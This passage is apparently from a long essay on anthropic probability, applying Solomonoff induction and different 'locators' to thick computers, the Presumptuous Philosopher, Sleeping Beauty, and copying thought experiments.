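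Christiano finds the second option worse, because he sees no point at which the new value could appear. Each layer might be able to run by itself before anyone separates them. It is also unclear whether two separate thin computers would become a single computer if they regularly compared their states and destroyed themselves if they ever differed. He therefore accepts that the thick computer counts double. An address can point to either of its layers, so the simulation has two descriptions both before and after the cut.

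The LessWrong commenter AgentME worked out a strange consequence of this. Suppose a thick computer with two layers will lose one of them if a fair coin lands heads. Heads would then remove half of the addresses that point to your simulation, so if the locator is a plain coordinate, you should expect tails at odds of two to one. If the computer had a hundred layers and heads destroyed all but one, the odds would be a hundred to one.

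AgentME proposes a different locator, which starts with the coordinates of an early state of the computer and then follows the machine through time. If the computer loses a layer, the tracking instructions hardly have to change, because there is still only one machine to follow. If it splits into two working computers, the program needs an extra bit to settle which of them to follow. Compared with the thick computer's weight before the change, the two locators give these results:

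| Change to the thick computer | Plain coordinates | Tracking locator |
|---|---|---|
| It loses a layer | 1/2 | about 1 |
| It splits into two thin computers | 1/2 for each | 1/2 for each |

With the tracking locator, you should assign heads a probability of about 1/2, as you would for any fair coin. The locator has to identify which matter still belongs to the machine, so it recognises more than a bare index does. But it only follows one particular thing over time and does not list others of the same kind, so it still does not define a reference class.

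The proposal handles changes in thickness better than constant thickness. A computer that has always been two atoms thick has two places where the tracking could start, so it may count double from the beginning. To avoid this, the locator would have to start from something that thick and thin computers have in equal numbers, such as an on-switch. Carlsmith asks why the shortest locator should pick out atoms at all, since one that picked out computers or causal structures would count a thick computer once.

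*Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* argues against double counting with a version of Sleeping Beauty. An experimenter runs a mind on either one thin computer or two, and the mind has to bet on which. Its best policy is to bet as if the probability of two computers were 2/3, because two computers place two bets. If the experimenter glues the two computers together, the thick computer places only one bet, so the best policy is to bet as if the probability were 1/2. The essay adds that a double-thick computer runs the same program as a thin one, so it would order the same number of dishes from a Chinese restaurant.

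That argument shows that thickness shouldn't affect a bet that pays out once. It is weaker as an argument about experience, because the difference between 2/3 and 1/2 comes from the number of bets. The essay itself warns that betting behaviour is not always a reliable guide to probability.

### What to expect and what to care about

Dai used a similar gap between bets and probabilities against his own theory. In a 2007 message, reposted in *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*, a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. You then guess whether it landed on 0, and if you are right, he will support your family. The copies are all identical and must give the same answer.

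There are 91 of you in the case where the die landed on 0 and 9 in the other nine cases put together, so if every copy counts equally, you should be 91% confident that it landed on 0. But Dai would still guess that it did not, because his family then gets the money in nine cases out of ten. He concludes that he cares about the measure of the outcomes he can affect and has no use for the measure of his own observer-moments.

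The 91% figure depends on the locator. A commenter under *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA* thinks Solomonoff induction would give 10%, because a program needs extra bits to specify one of the clones. That is right for a tracking locator, which divides the original's weight among its 91 successors. But if the locator uses plain coordinates and the new copies fill cells that would otherwise be empty, the argument fails because each copy has an address of the usual length.

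AgentME accepts 91% for the sake of argument and denies that it conflicts with guessing "not 0". On this view, 91% is how strongly you should expect to find a 0, while 10% is the chance that deciding beforehand to answer "0" will prove useful. Your family, who haven't been copied, should also give 0 a probability of only 10%. The scientist pays once per throw, not once per copy, so the 10% should guide your guess. If he instead gave a good meal to every copy that guessed correctly, guessing "0" would produce 91 meals in one case out of ten, and guessing "not 0" would produce one meal in each of the other nine. Someone who cared about the total number of meals should then guess "0".

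Dai's example shows that you can sometimes make a decision without using the 91% figure, though it does not show that the figure is false. Once you know how your answer affects each outcome and how much you value that outcome, you can choose without asking which copy you are. Armstrong's decision theory works the same way.

Dai raised a separate difficulty about predicting one's own future. Suppose someone copies you today and copies the copy tomorrow. Should you expect to be the original afterwards with probability 1/2 or 1/3? UDASSA gives weights to the three people who exist at the end, but it doesn't connect them with the person who existed at the start.

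Each kind of locator gives one of the two candidate answers. Plain coordinates give the three people equal weight, so the original gets 1/3. A tracking locator that spends one bit on each copying gives the original 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. But these are only weights on people at one time, and Dai argues that nothing in the theory turns them into a chance of becoming one of those people. In his view, a strict follower of UDASSA should say that there is no such thing as becoming your copy and make choices using the weights.

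Using the weights to make choices raises another problem. Dai imagines that you live on a computer two atoms thick and must choose between moving to a thinner one and letting a coin toss decide whether your simulation ends. With plain coordinates, the move halves your weight and the coin toss halves it on average. Hardly anyone would be indifferent between these options, but you should be if weight is all that matters.

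Dai came to think that we don't need an objective measure. He couldn't say what would justify choosing one of the infinitely many universal machines. He tried replacing programs with descriptions in set theory, which covers more mathematics, but then he had to choose a set theory. But if nobody is drawing observer-moments at random, the weights don't have to be objective. They can instead express how much you care about each outcome, and they can differ from one person to another. You could then ignore the thickness of a computer if it doesn't matter to you.

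Carlsmith thinks soul magnetism is less mysterious on this reading but still hard to defend. We are used to people caring about arbitrary things, but it would be wrong to treat the numbers on their doors as a reason to give Joe 1 a lollipop instead of saving Joe 100's arm. Dai's version doesn't require this, since it lets you care about both men equally, but that means the universal distribution no longer settles how much each person counts.

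An inductor who only wants to predict what she will see next can't do the same so easily. Her probability of seeing red depends on the weights of the four cells that hold her record, and how much she cares about each robot seems to be the wrong kind of fact to determine that probability.

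## Whether more copies make a theory more probable

The weights of locators also affect which theory of the universe an inductor should believe. If one theory predicts a trillion times as many copies of her as another, programs have a trillion times as many places to read her record. Under SIA, all of those places count in the theory's favour. A Solomonoff inductor must also account for the bits needed to specify one of them, so how much the extra copies favour the theory depends on the kind of locator.

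### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's best-known case against SIA is set in 2100, when physicists have only two candidate theories left. The universe contains 10<sup>24</sup> observers under the small theory and 10<sup>36</sup> under the large one. Theoretical arguments favour neither, and a simple experiment will soon refute one of them. A philosopher tells the physicists that the experiment is unnecessary because the large theory is already about a trillion times more likely to be true.

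Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, write the philosopher's rule as

$$P(N = n \mid \text{you exist}) \;\propto\; n \times P(N = n),$$

where *N* is the number of observers. The priors are equal, so the odds are 10<sup>36</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>, or a trillion to one. Bostrom and Ćirković consider this close to a refutation of SIA.

To see what an inductor would say, assume that exact copies of you make up the same share of the observers under both theories. The toy world of 1,024 cells had sixteen robots, four of them with your record. A doubled version has 2,048 cells and 32 robots, eight of them with your record. Let its program also take *w* bits, since the physicists have no reason to prefer either theory. A coordinate now takes 11 bits instead of 10, so the coordinate programs together weigh

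$$8 \times 2^{-(w+11)} = 2^{-w} \times \frac{8}{2048} = 2^{-w} \times \frac{4}{1024}.$$

The number that picks a robot from the detector's list now takes 5 bits instead of 4, so the detector programs together weigh

$$8 \times 2^{-(w+d+5)} = 2^{-(w+d)} \times \frac{8}{32} = 2^{-(w+d)} \times \frac{4}{16}.$$

Both totals are the same as before, because doubling the world doubles the number of programs that locate you and halves the weight of each. Forty doublings multiply your copies by about 1.1 trillion and add 40 bits to every locator, so the totals still don't change. In three-dimensional space, adding one bit for each axis lengthens each locator by three bits and covers eight times the volume, and so eight times as many people. Under this inductor, the physicists would therefore still need to do their experiment.

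### What it costs to number the copies

The LessWrong post that started the argument about hard-coded indices reached a different figure. In it, the philosopher describes a theory as a bundle of hypotheses, one for each copy of you. If each hypothesis had the same weight as the single hypothesis of a one-copy theory, a theory with a trillion copies would get SIA's trillion-to-one odds. But the inductor points out that "I am person 10,000,000,000" takes more bits to say than "I am person 1".

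The number *i* has about log<sub>2</sub> *i* binary digits, so the post gives copy *i* a weight of about 2 to the minus log<sub>2</sub> *i*, which is 1/*i*. The total for a trillion copies is

$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac{1}{10^{12}} \approx 28.$$

A theory with a trillion copies would then be only 28 times as likely as a theory with one. The post's author was uneasy about this, partly because the odds change if both populations grow by the same factor. The sums give odds of about 10 to 1 for ten trillion copies against ten (the post's rougher formula gives 8 to 1), and about 2 to 1 for a trillion trillion against a trillion.

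Solomonoff induction doesn't give the figure of 28, because plain binary numerals are not self-delimiting. A program can instead use indices of a fixed length, which is 40 bits for a trillion copies, or a code that marks where each number ends. The sum of 1/*i* also grows without limit, so an infinite population would get infinite weight, which no self-delimiting code allows.

If the self-delimiting code is the simple one from the open-ended search for robots, the three ways of counting compare as follows:

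| Copies under the two theories | Fixed-length indices | Weights of 1/*i* | Simple self-delimiting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10<sup>12</sup> | 1 to 1 | 28 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 10 and 10<sup>13</sup> | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 10<sup>12</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

With the self-delimiting code, the first copy has half of the maximum total weight for any number of copies, so the odds against a single copy can't exceed 2 to 1. Another code might give the first copy a tenth of the weight and allow odds of 10 to 1, but every such code has a fixed limit. If a detector finds only one copy, it needs no index, and even the 2 to 1 advantage disappears. A commenter on the post made this correction and noted that it gives the philosopher less support than the figure of 28 did.

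### A larger universe or a more crowded one

Ken Olum, who defends SIA, accepts that the philosopher would be right if the two theories started with equal probabilities, but he suggests that they might not. His analogy is a stranger who asks you for a dollar and promises you ten tomorrow. You refuse, and you would still refuse if promised ten million. If you are maximising your expected money, you must think that larger promises are proportionately less likely to be kept. Perhaps a theory should also start out less probable in proportion to the size of the universe it describes.

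Bostrom and Ćirković find the analogy weak. They argue that scientists usually judge a theory's simplicity by how many independent assumptions and adjustable numbers it has, not by how much matter or space it implies. Cosmologists are also not reluctant to believe in enormous universes.

Programs with coordinates provide the justification that Olum's prior lacked. Their weight is proportional to *m*/*N*, where *m* is the number of your copies and *N* is the number of cells. Multiplying by *m* favours theories with many copies, as SIA does, while dividing by *N* penalises large universes, as Olum proposed. The penalty arises because a program that predicts your observations has to contain your coordinates, which are longer in larger universes.

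Bostrom and Ćirković give a second case, in which Olum's penalty does not help. By 2200 the physicists have replaced both theories with two new ones, which agree about the size of the universe. Under the crowded theory, observers are a trillion times as dense as under the sparse one. Civilisations are so rare under both that we could not expect to see another, so nothing we observe shows which theory is true. The philosopher declares the sparse theory a trillion times less likely. He bets the physicists ten thousand dollars to one thousand that their experiment will favour the crowded theory, and he loses. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, so he still gives the sparse theory only one chance in a million and accepts the same bet on a repeat of the experiment.

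The story is somewhat unfair to the philosopher, since under SIA he would almost never lose the first bet. But it shows how much experimental evidence he could have to reject if he accepts SIA.

In this case the two kinds of locator disagree. If copies of you are also a trillion times as dense under the crowded theory, *m*/*N* is a trillion times as large, and the coordinate programs favor that theory, as the philosopher does. The extra copies occupy cells that already had addresses, so they add no bits to anyone's locator. A detector for observers gives the two theories equal weight, because the number of copies and the length of the list grow together. Bostrom and Ćirković consider a penalty on the number of observers, which would have the same effect, but reject it because it is equally unjustified and simply cancels SIA.

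A commenter on the LessWrong post thought coordinates could not much change the odds, because we would notice any copies close to us. That is a good answer when the rival theories disagree about our own neighbourhood, but in the crowded universe even the nearest copies are too far away to see.

The inductor adds both kinds of program together, so her verdict depends on the length of the detector. Say that there is one observer in every 2<sup>1000</sup> cells under the sparse theory and one in every 2<sup>960</sup> under the crowded theory, a difference of about a trillion:

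| Length of the detector | Odds in favour of the crowded theory |
|---|---|
| 900 bits | 1 to 1 |
| 980 bits | about a million to one |
| 1,100 bits | about a trillion to one |

A follower of Solomonoff induction therefore isn't necessarily more modest than the philosopher. Unlike him, she doesn't consider a universe more probable because it is larger, but she does consider it more probable because it is more crowded if the shortest description of an observer is too long.

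### The opposite presumption

With a small change to Bostrom's story, SSA leads to an equally presumptuous conclusion. In *Another presumptuous philosopher*, humanity knows that it is alone in the universe and that it will survive until the end of time. Under one theory, time lasts long enough for 10<sup>24</sup> people to live, and under the other, long enough for 10<sup>36</sup>. A philosopher who relies on SSA concludes that the shorter future is a trillion times more likely, because people as early as us make up a much larger share of its population. The doomsday argument uses the same reasoning. The SSA and SIA philosophers would each accept the physicists' odds in the other's story.

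Here the extra people all live later, so they do not have your record. A detector with fixed-length indices gives the philosopher's answer, because the extra people lengthen the list without adding copies of you. But if the detector lists people in order of birth, a self-delimiting index can give you the same number, with a code of the same length, under both theories.

For the 100 billionth person, a fixed-length index takes 80 bits under the first theory and 120 under the second, while the simple self-delimiting code takes 73 bits under both. Ignoring the few bits needed to choose between the codes, the programs with 73-bit indices contribute nearly all the probability under both theories, so the odds for the shorter future are only about 1.01 to 1.

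This does not refute the doomsday argument in general. With 200 billion people in the short future and 200 trillion in the long one, fixed-length indices take 38 and 48 bits, far fewer than the 73 needed to write out the inductor's birth rank with an end marker. Most of the original thousand-to-one shift therefore remains with these codes. The inductor avoids it only when her birth rank is so low relative to the total population that writing it out with an end marker takes fewer bits than a fixed-length index.

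### Sleeping Beauty in bits

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the copies are wakings of the same person, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) says the debate over whether she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 is unfinished, and two papers from 2026 take opposite sides.

*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2 as the probability of heads, using the philosopher David Lewis's argument that Beauty learns nothing new by waking. Conditioning on waking could lower the probability of heads to 1/3 only if she might not wake after heads, but the set-up guarantees that she does. Elga's answer of 1/3 is a weighted average. He gives heads a probability of 1/2 if today is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and gives Monday a probability of 2/3.

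*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends the answer of 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem by distinguishing the fact that Beauty wakes at least once from the fact that she is awake now. It supports this with the example of an outsider who reasons like Neal's Prince.

Solomonoff induction gives every program a definite weight, so it might seem able to settle the dispute over the Sleeping Beauty problem. A post on LessWrong argues that it gives tails a probability of 1/3. The post reverses the usual labels, so heads means waking on both Monday and Tuesday, and tails means waking only on Monday.

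The post starts from the view that all three wakings are equally simple and get 1/3 each. It then gives the case for assigning 1/2 to Monday-tails. If you know that the coin landed tails, you know that it is Monday, but if it landed heads, you need another bit for the day. Monday-tails is therefore one bit shorter than either heads waking and gets twice the weight of each. The post answers that Tuesday-heads can be equally short, because anyone who knows that it is Tuesday knows that the coin landed heads. Monday-heads is one bit longer but has two descriptions, "Monday and heads" and "heads and Monday". Each has half the weight of the shorter descriptions, so together they give Monday-heads the same weight as the other two wakings, and all three get 1/3.

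This count leaves some descriptions out. "Monday and tails" also describes the tails waking, and "heads and Tuesday" also describes the Tuesday one. To count everything, let the first bit of the code choose whether to state the coin or the day first. The second bit states that fact, and a third bit states the other one if it is still open:

| Waking | Coin first | Day first | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
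| Monday-tails | 2 bits, 1/4 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Tuesday-heads | 3 bits, 1/8 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Monday-heads | 3 bits, 1/8 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 1/4 |

The weights add up to 1, and tails gets 3/8, which is neither 1/2 nor 1/3. Other codes give other answers. If descriptions that state the coin first have a share *p* of the total weight, the probability of tails is

$$\frac{p}{2} + \frac{1-p}{4} = \frac{1+p}{4}.$$

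This is 1/2 if the coin always comes first and 1/4 if the day does. It is 1/3 only if *p* is 1/3, which means the instruction to state the coin first must be exactly one bit longer than the one to state the day first.

Stating the coin first is more natural for a program that generates a world and then looks for Beauty in it, since the world has to include the toss. A program that starts with "Tuesday" would have to work back from the day to the coin. Even with the coin first, the probability of tails depends on how the program locates Beauty. A detector for her wakings needs no index on tails and one bit on heads to pick between her two wakings, so tails gets 1/2. Coordinates in time take the same number of bits for every waking, so all three wakings have equal weight and tails gets 1/3. SSA gave the same answers, 1/2 when Beauty's reference class contained only her own wakings and 1/3 when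 it contained everybody's.

Her memory loss complicates this further, because a Solomonoff inductor predicts the continuation of one uninterrupted record. On Tuesday, Beauty's record goes straight from Sunday to Tuesday, so a locator that follows her senses through the week needs an instruction to skip Monday. If that instruction takes 5 bits, the two Monday wakings get about 49% each and Tuesday gets less than 2%. The probability of tails is again close to 1/2, but for a different reason. Beauty would be about 98% sure that it is Monday, compared with 75% on Lewis's answer and 67% on Elga's.

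### Killing observers and never creating them

The post on Sleeping Beauty also defends SIA's verdict on the two theories of 2100. In its example, Omega, a powerful being, tells you that the universe held 10<sup>36</sup> observers until a minute ago. Omega then pressed a button that tossed a fair coin and, if it landed heads, killed all but a trillion of them at random. You are alive, so you should be almost certain that the coin landed tails. The post claims that the Presumptuous Philosopher's situation is the same in every way that matters.

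The verdict about the button is right, since your chance of surviving was only 1 in 10<sup>24</sup> on heads. But SSA gives the same verdict if the reference class includes everyone who has ever lived, because the victims are still members. Under Bostrom's small theory, the missing observers never existed, so they don't belong to anyone's reference class. Someone who rejects SIA can therefore accept the reasoning about the button and still reject the philosopher's. The example assumes that never creating an observer has the same effect on the odds as killing one, which is what the two sides dispute.

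### Three deals for chocolate

*Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* makes a different argument for SIA, with a game that combines copying and killing. Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to copy you. An inductor who needs one extra bit to say which copy she is gives a probability of 1/2 to being uncopied and 1/4 to being each of the copies. Later, Omega will shoot one of the two copies, chosen by a fixed rule. The survivor does not find out that anyone copied her. Omega offers three deals in chocolate bars, two before the shooting and one after it:

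| | Uncopied | Copy who survives | Copy who dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deal | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Second deal | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Third deal, after the shooting | −2 | +2.1 | none |
| Total | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

The first deal has an expected value of 2/2 − 1.9/4 − 1.9/4 = 0.05 bars, so the inductor accepts it. The second is worth 1/4 − 0.5/4 = 0.125 bars, and she accepts that too. After the shooting only one copy is left, so according to the post she no longer needs the extra bit. Being uncopied and being the survivor are now equally likely, so the third deal is worth 2.1/2 − 2/2 = 0.05 bars and she accepts it as well. At the end, the uncopied person has gained nothing and both copies have lost chocolate.

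One commenter replied that the probabilities after the shooting are wrong, because a hypothesis in Solomonoff induction has to account for the inductor's whole history. Discovering that she is still alive rules out the hypothesis that she is the copy who dies, but doesn't shorten the others. The remaining weights of 1/2 and 1/4 become 2/3 for being uncopied and 1/3 for being the survivor. The third deal is then worth 2.1/3 − 4/3 = −0.63 bars, so she refuses it.

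The post's author asked what happens if a program locates her by a property that only one living person has. The commenter answered that the dead copy is still part of the universe's history, so a search through that history finds two people. A program could search only for people who are alive after the time *t* of the shooting, but describing *t* takes extra bits. This multiplies the weight of the best such programs by 2<sup>−*K*(*t*)</sup>, where *K*(*t*) is the length of the shortest description of *t*. If *K*(*t*) is 10 bits, including these programs raises the survivor's probability only from 33.3% to 33.4%.

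Another commenter compared two universes. If the universe consists of one human and an immense number of paperclips, a short program can find you by looking for things that aren't paperclips. This search finds two people both after the copying and after the shooting, so you refuse the third deal. If the universe is full of interesting objects and coordinates are the shortest way to locate you, each of the three positions has a probability of 1/3. You then refuse the first deal, which is worth 2/3 − 3.8/3 = −0.6 bars.

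A program that searches only for people who outlive the shooting gives another result. It finds one person whether or not Omega made a copy, so it needs no index. If those programs dominated, you would have a probability of 1/2 of being the survivor from the beginning and would refuse the second deal:

| Locator | Uncopied, survivor, victim | After the shooting | Refused deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for people, alive or dead | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/3 | Third (−0.63) |
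| Coordinates | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | First (−0.60) |
| Search for those who survive | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | Second (−0.25) |

The totals for the three people are 0, −0.3 and −0.9, so no fixed set of probabilities gives all three deals a positive expected value. The shooting doesn't change this if the inductor just removes the dead copy and rescales, because rescaling can't turn a bad deal into a good one. She accepts all three deals only if she uses the first row of the table before the shooting and one of the other rows afterwards. The commenters came close to this conclusion when they suggested that a copy who everyone knows will survive must also be easy to specify beforehand.

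The game therefore doesn't support SIA over Solomonoff induction. It is an argument against changing locators halfway through.

### Predicting and choosing

A commenter under *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* thought the game was also unfair because Solomonoff induction is only supposed to predict what the inductor will observe, while the game relies on unstated assumptions about her preferences, including those about other copies. The commenter adds that AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose the actions with the highest expected reward, would not behave like the player in the story.

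A method of prediction doesn't determine what anyone should want, but the game needs fewer assumptions than the commenter suggests. The expected values are correct for a player who cares only about her own chocolate, as long as she has a probability of being each of the three people.

Adlam would question those probabilities, because she holds that credences between exact duplicates express the reasoner's goals. On this view, giving each of the three people 1/3 means valuing every copy's chocolate equally. Giving the uncopied person 1/2 and the copies 1/4 each means valuing the average amount of chocolate per person in each outcome, which Armstrong's decision theory allows. Someone who averages only over living copies would accept all three deals, because the shooting changes how many copies she averages over. She loses because her goal changes with the population, and she would lose even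 if she never used Solomonoff induction.

Some questions about copies involve no choice. Suppose a machine scans you, destroys the original and makes many copies, each of which will see something different. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) grants that giving every copy the same probability seems natural. But the machine might make an infinite series of copies, perhaps at different times, each differing very slightly from the one before. Infinitely many copies can't all have the same probability. Distant copies would also be hardly like you at all, yet the series has no obvious point at which the copies stop being you.

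Jones and Müller consider a rule that assigns probabilities without counting copies. A copy with future observations *y* gets probability *M*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is your record so far and *M* is conditional algorithmic probability. This probability is high when *y* is easy to compress given *x*. For example, if your record is a long run of 1s, the probability that the next few observations are also 1s is close to 1. Two copies whose futures are equally long and unrelated to your past get about equal probabilities, so in some special cases the rule approximately agrees with Elga's principle that duplicates deserve equal credence.

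The rule that Jones and Müller describe can also disagree with dividing probability equally among the copies. One commenter on the chocolate game imagined that Omega makes 10<sup>100</sup> copies and tells each a different 100-digit number. An equal division gives the number consisting of a hundred zeros the same chance as any other. Jones and Müller's rule gives it a much larger chance than a typical number, because a short program can print it. If Omega told a second copy the same number, that would not by itself change the chance of seeing it, since *M* depends on what the copies observe and not on how many observe it.
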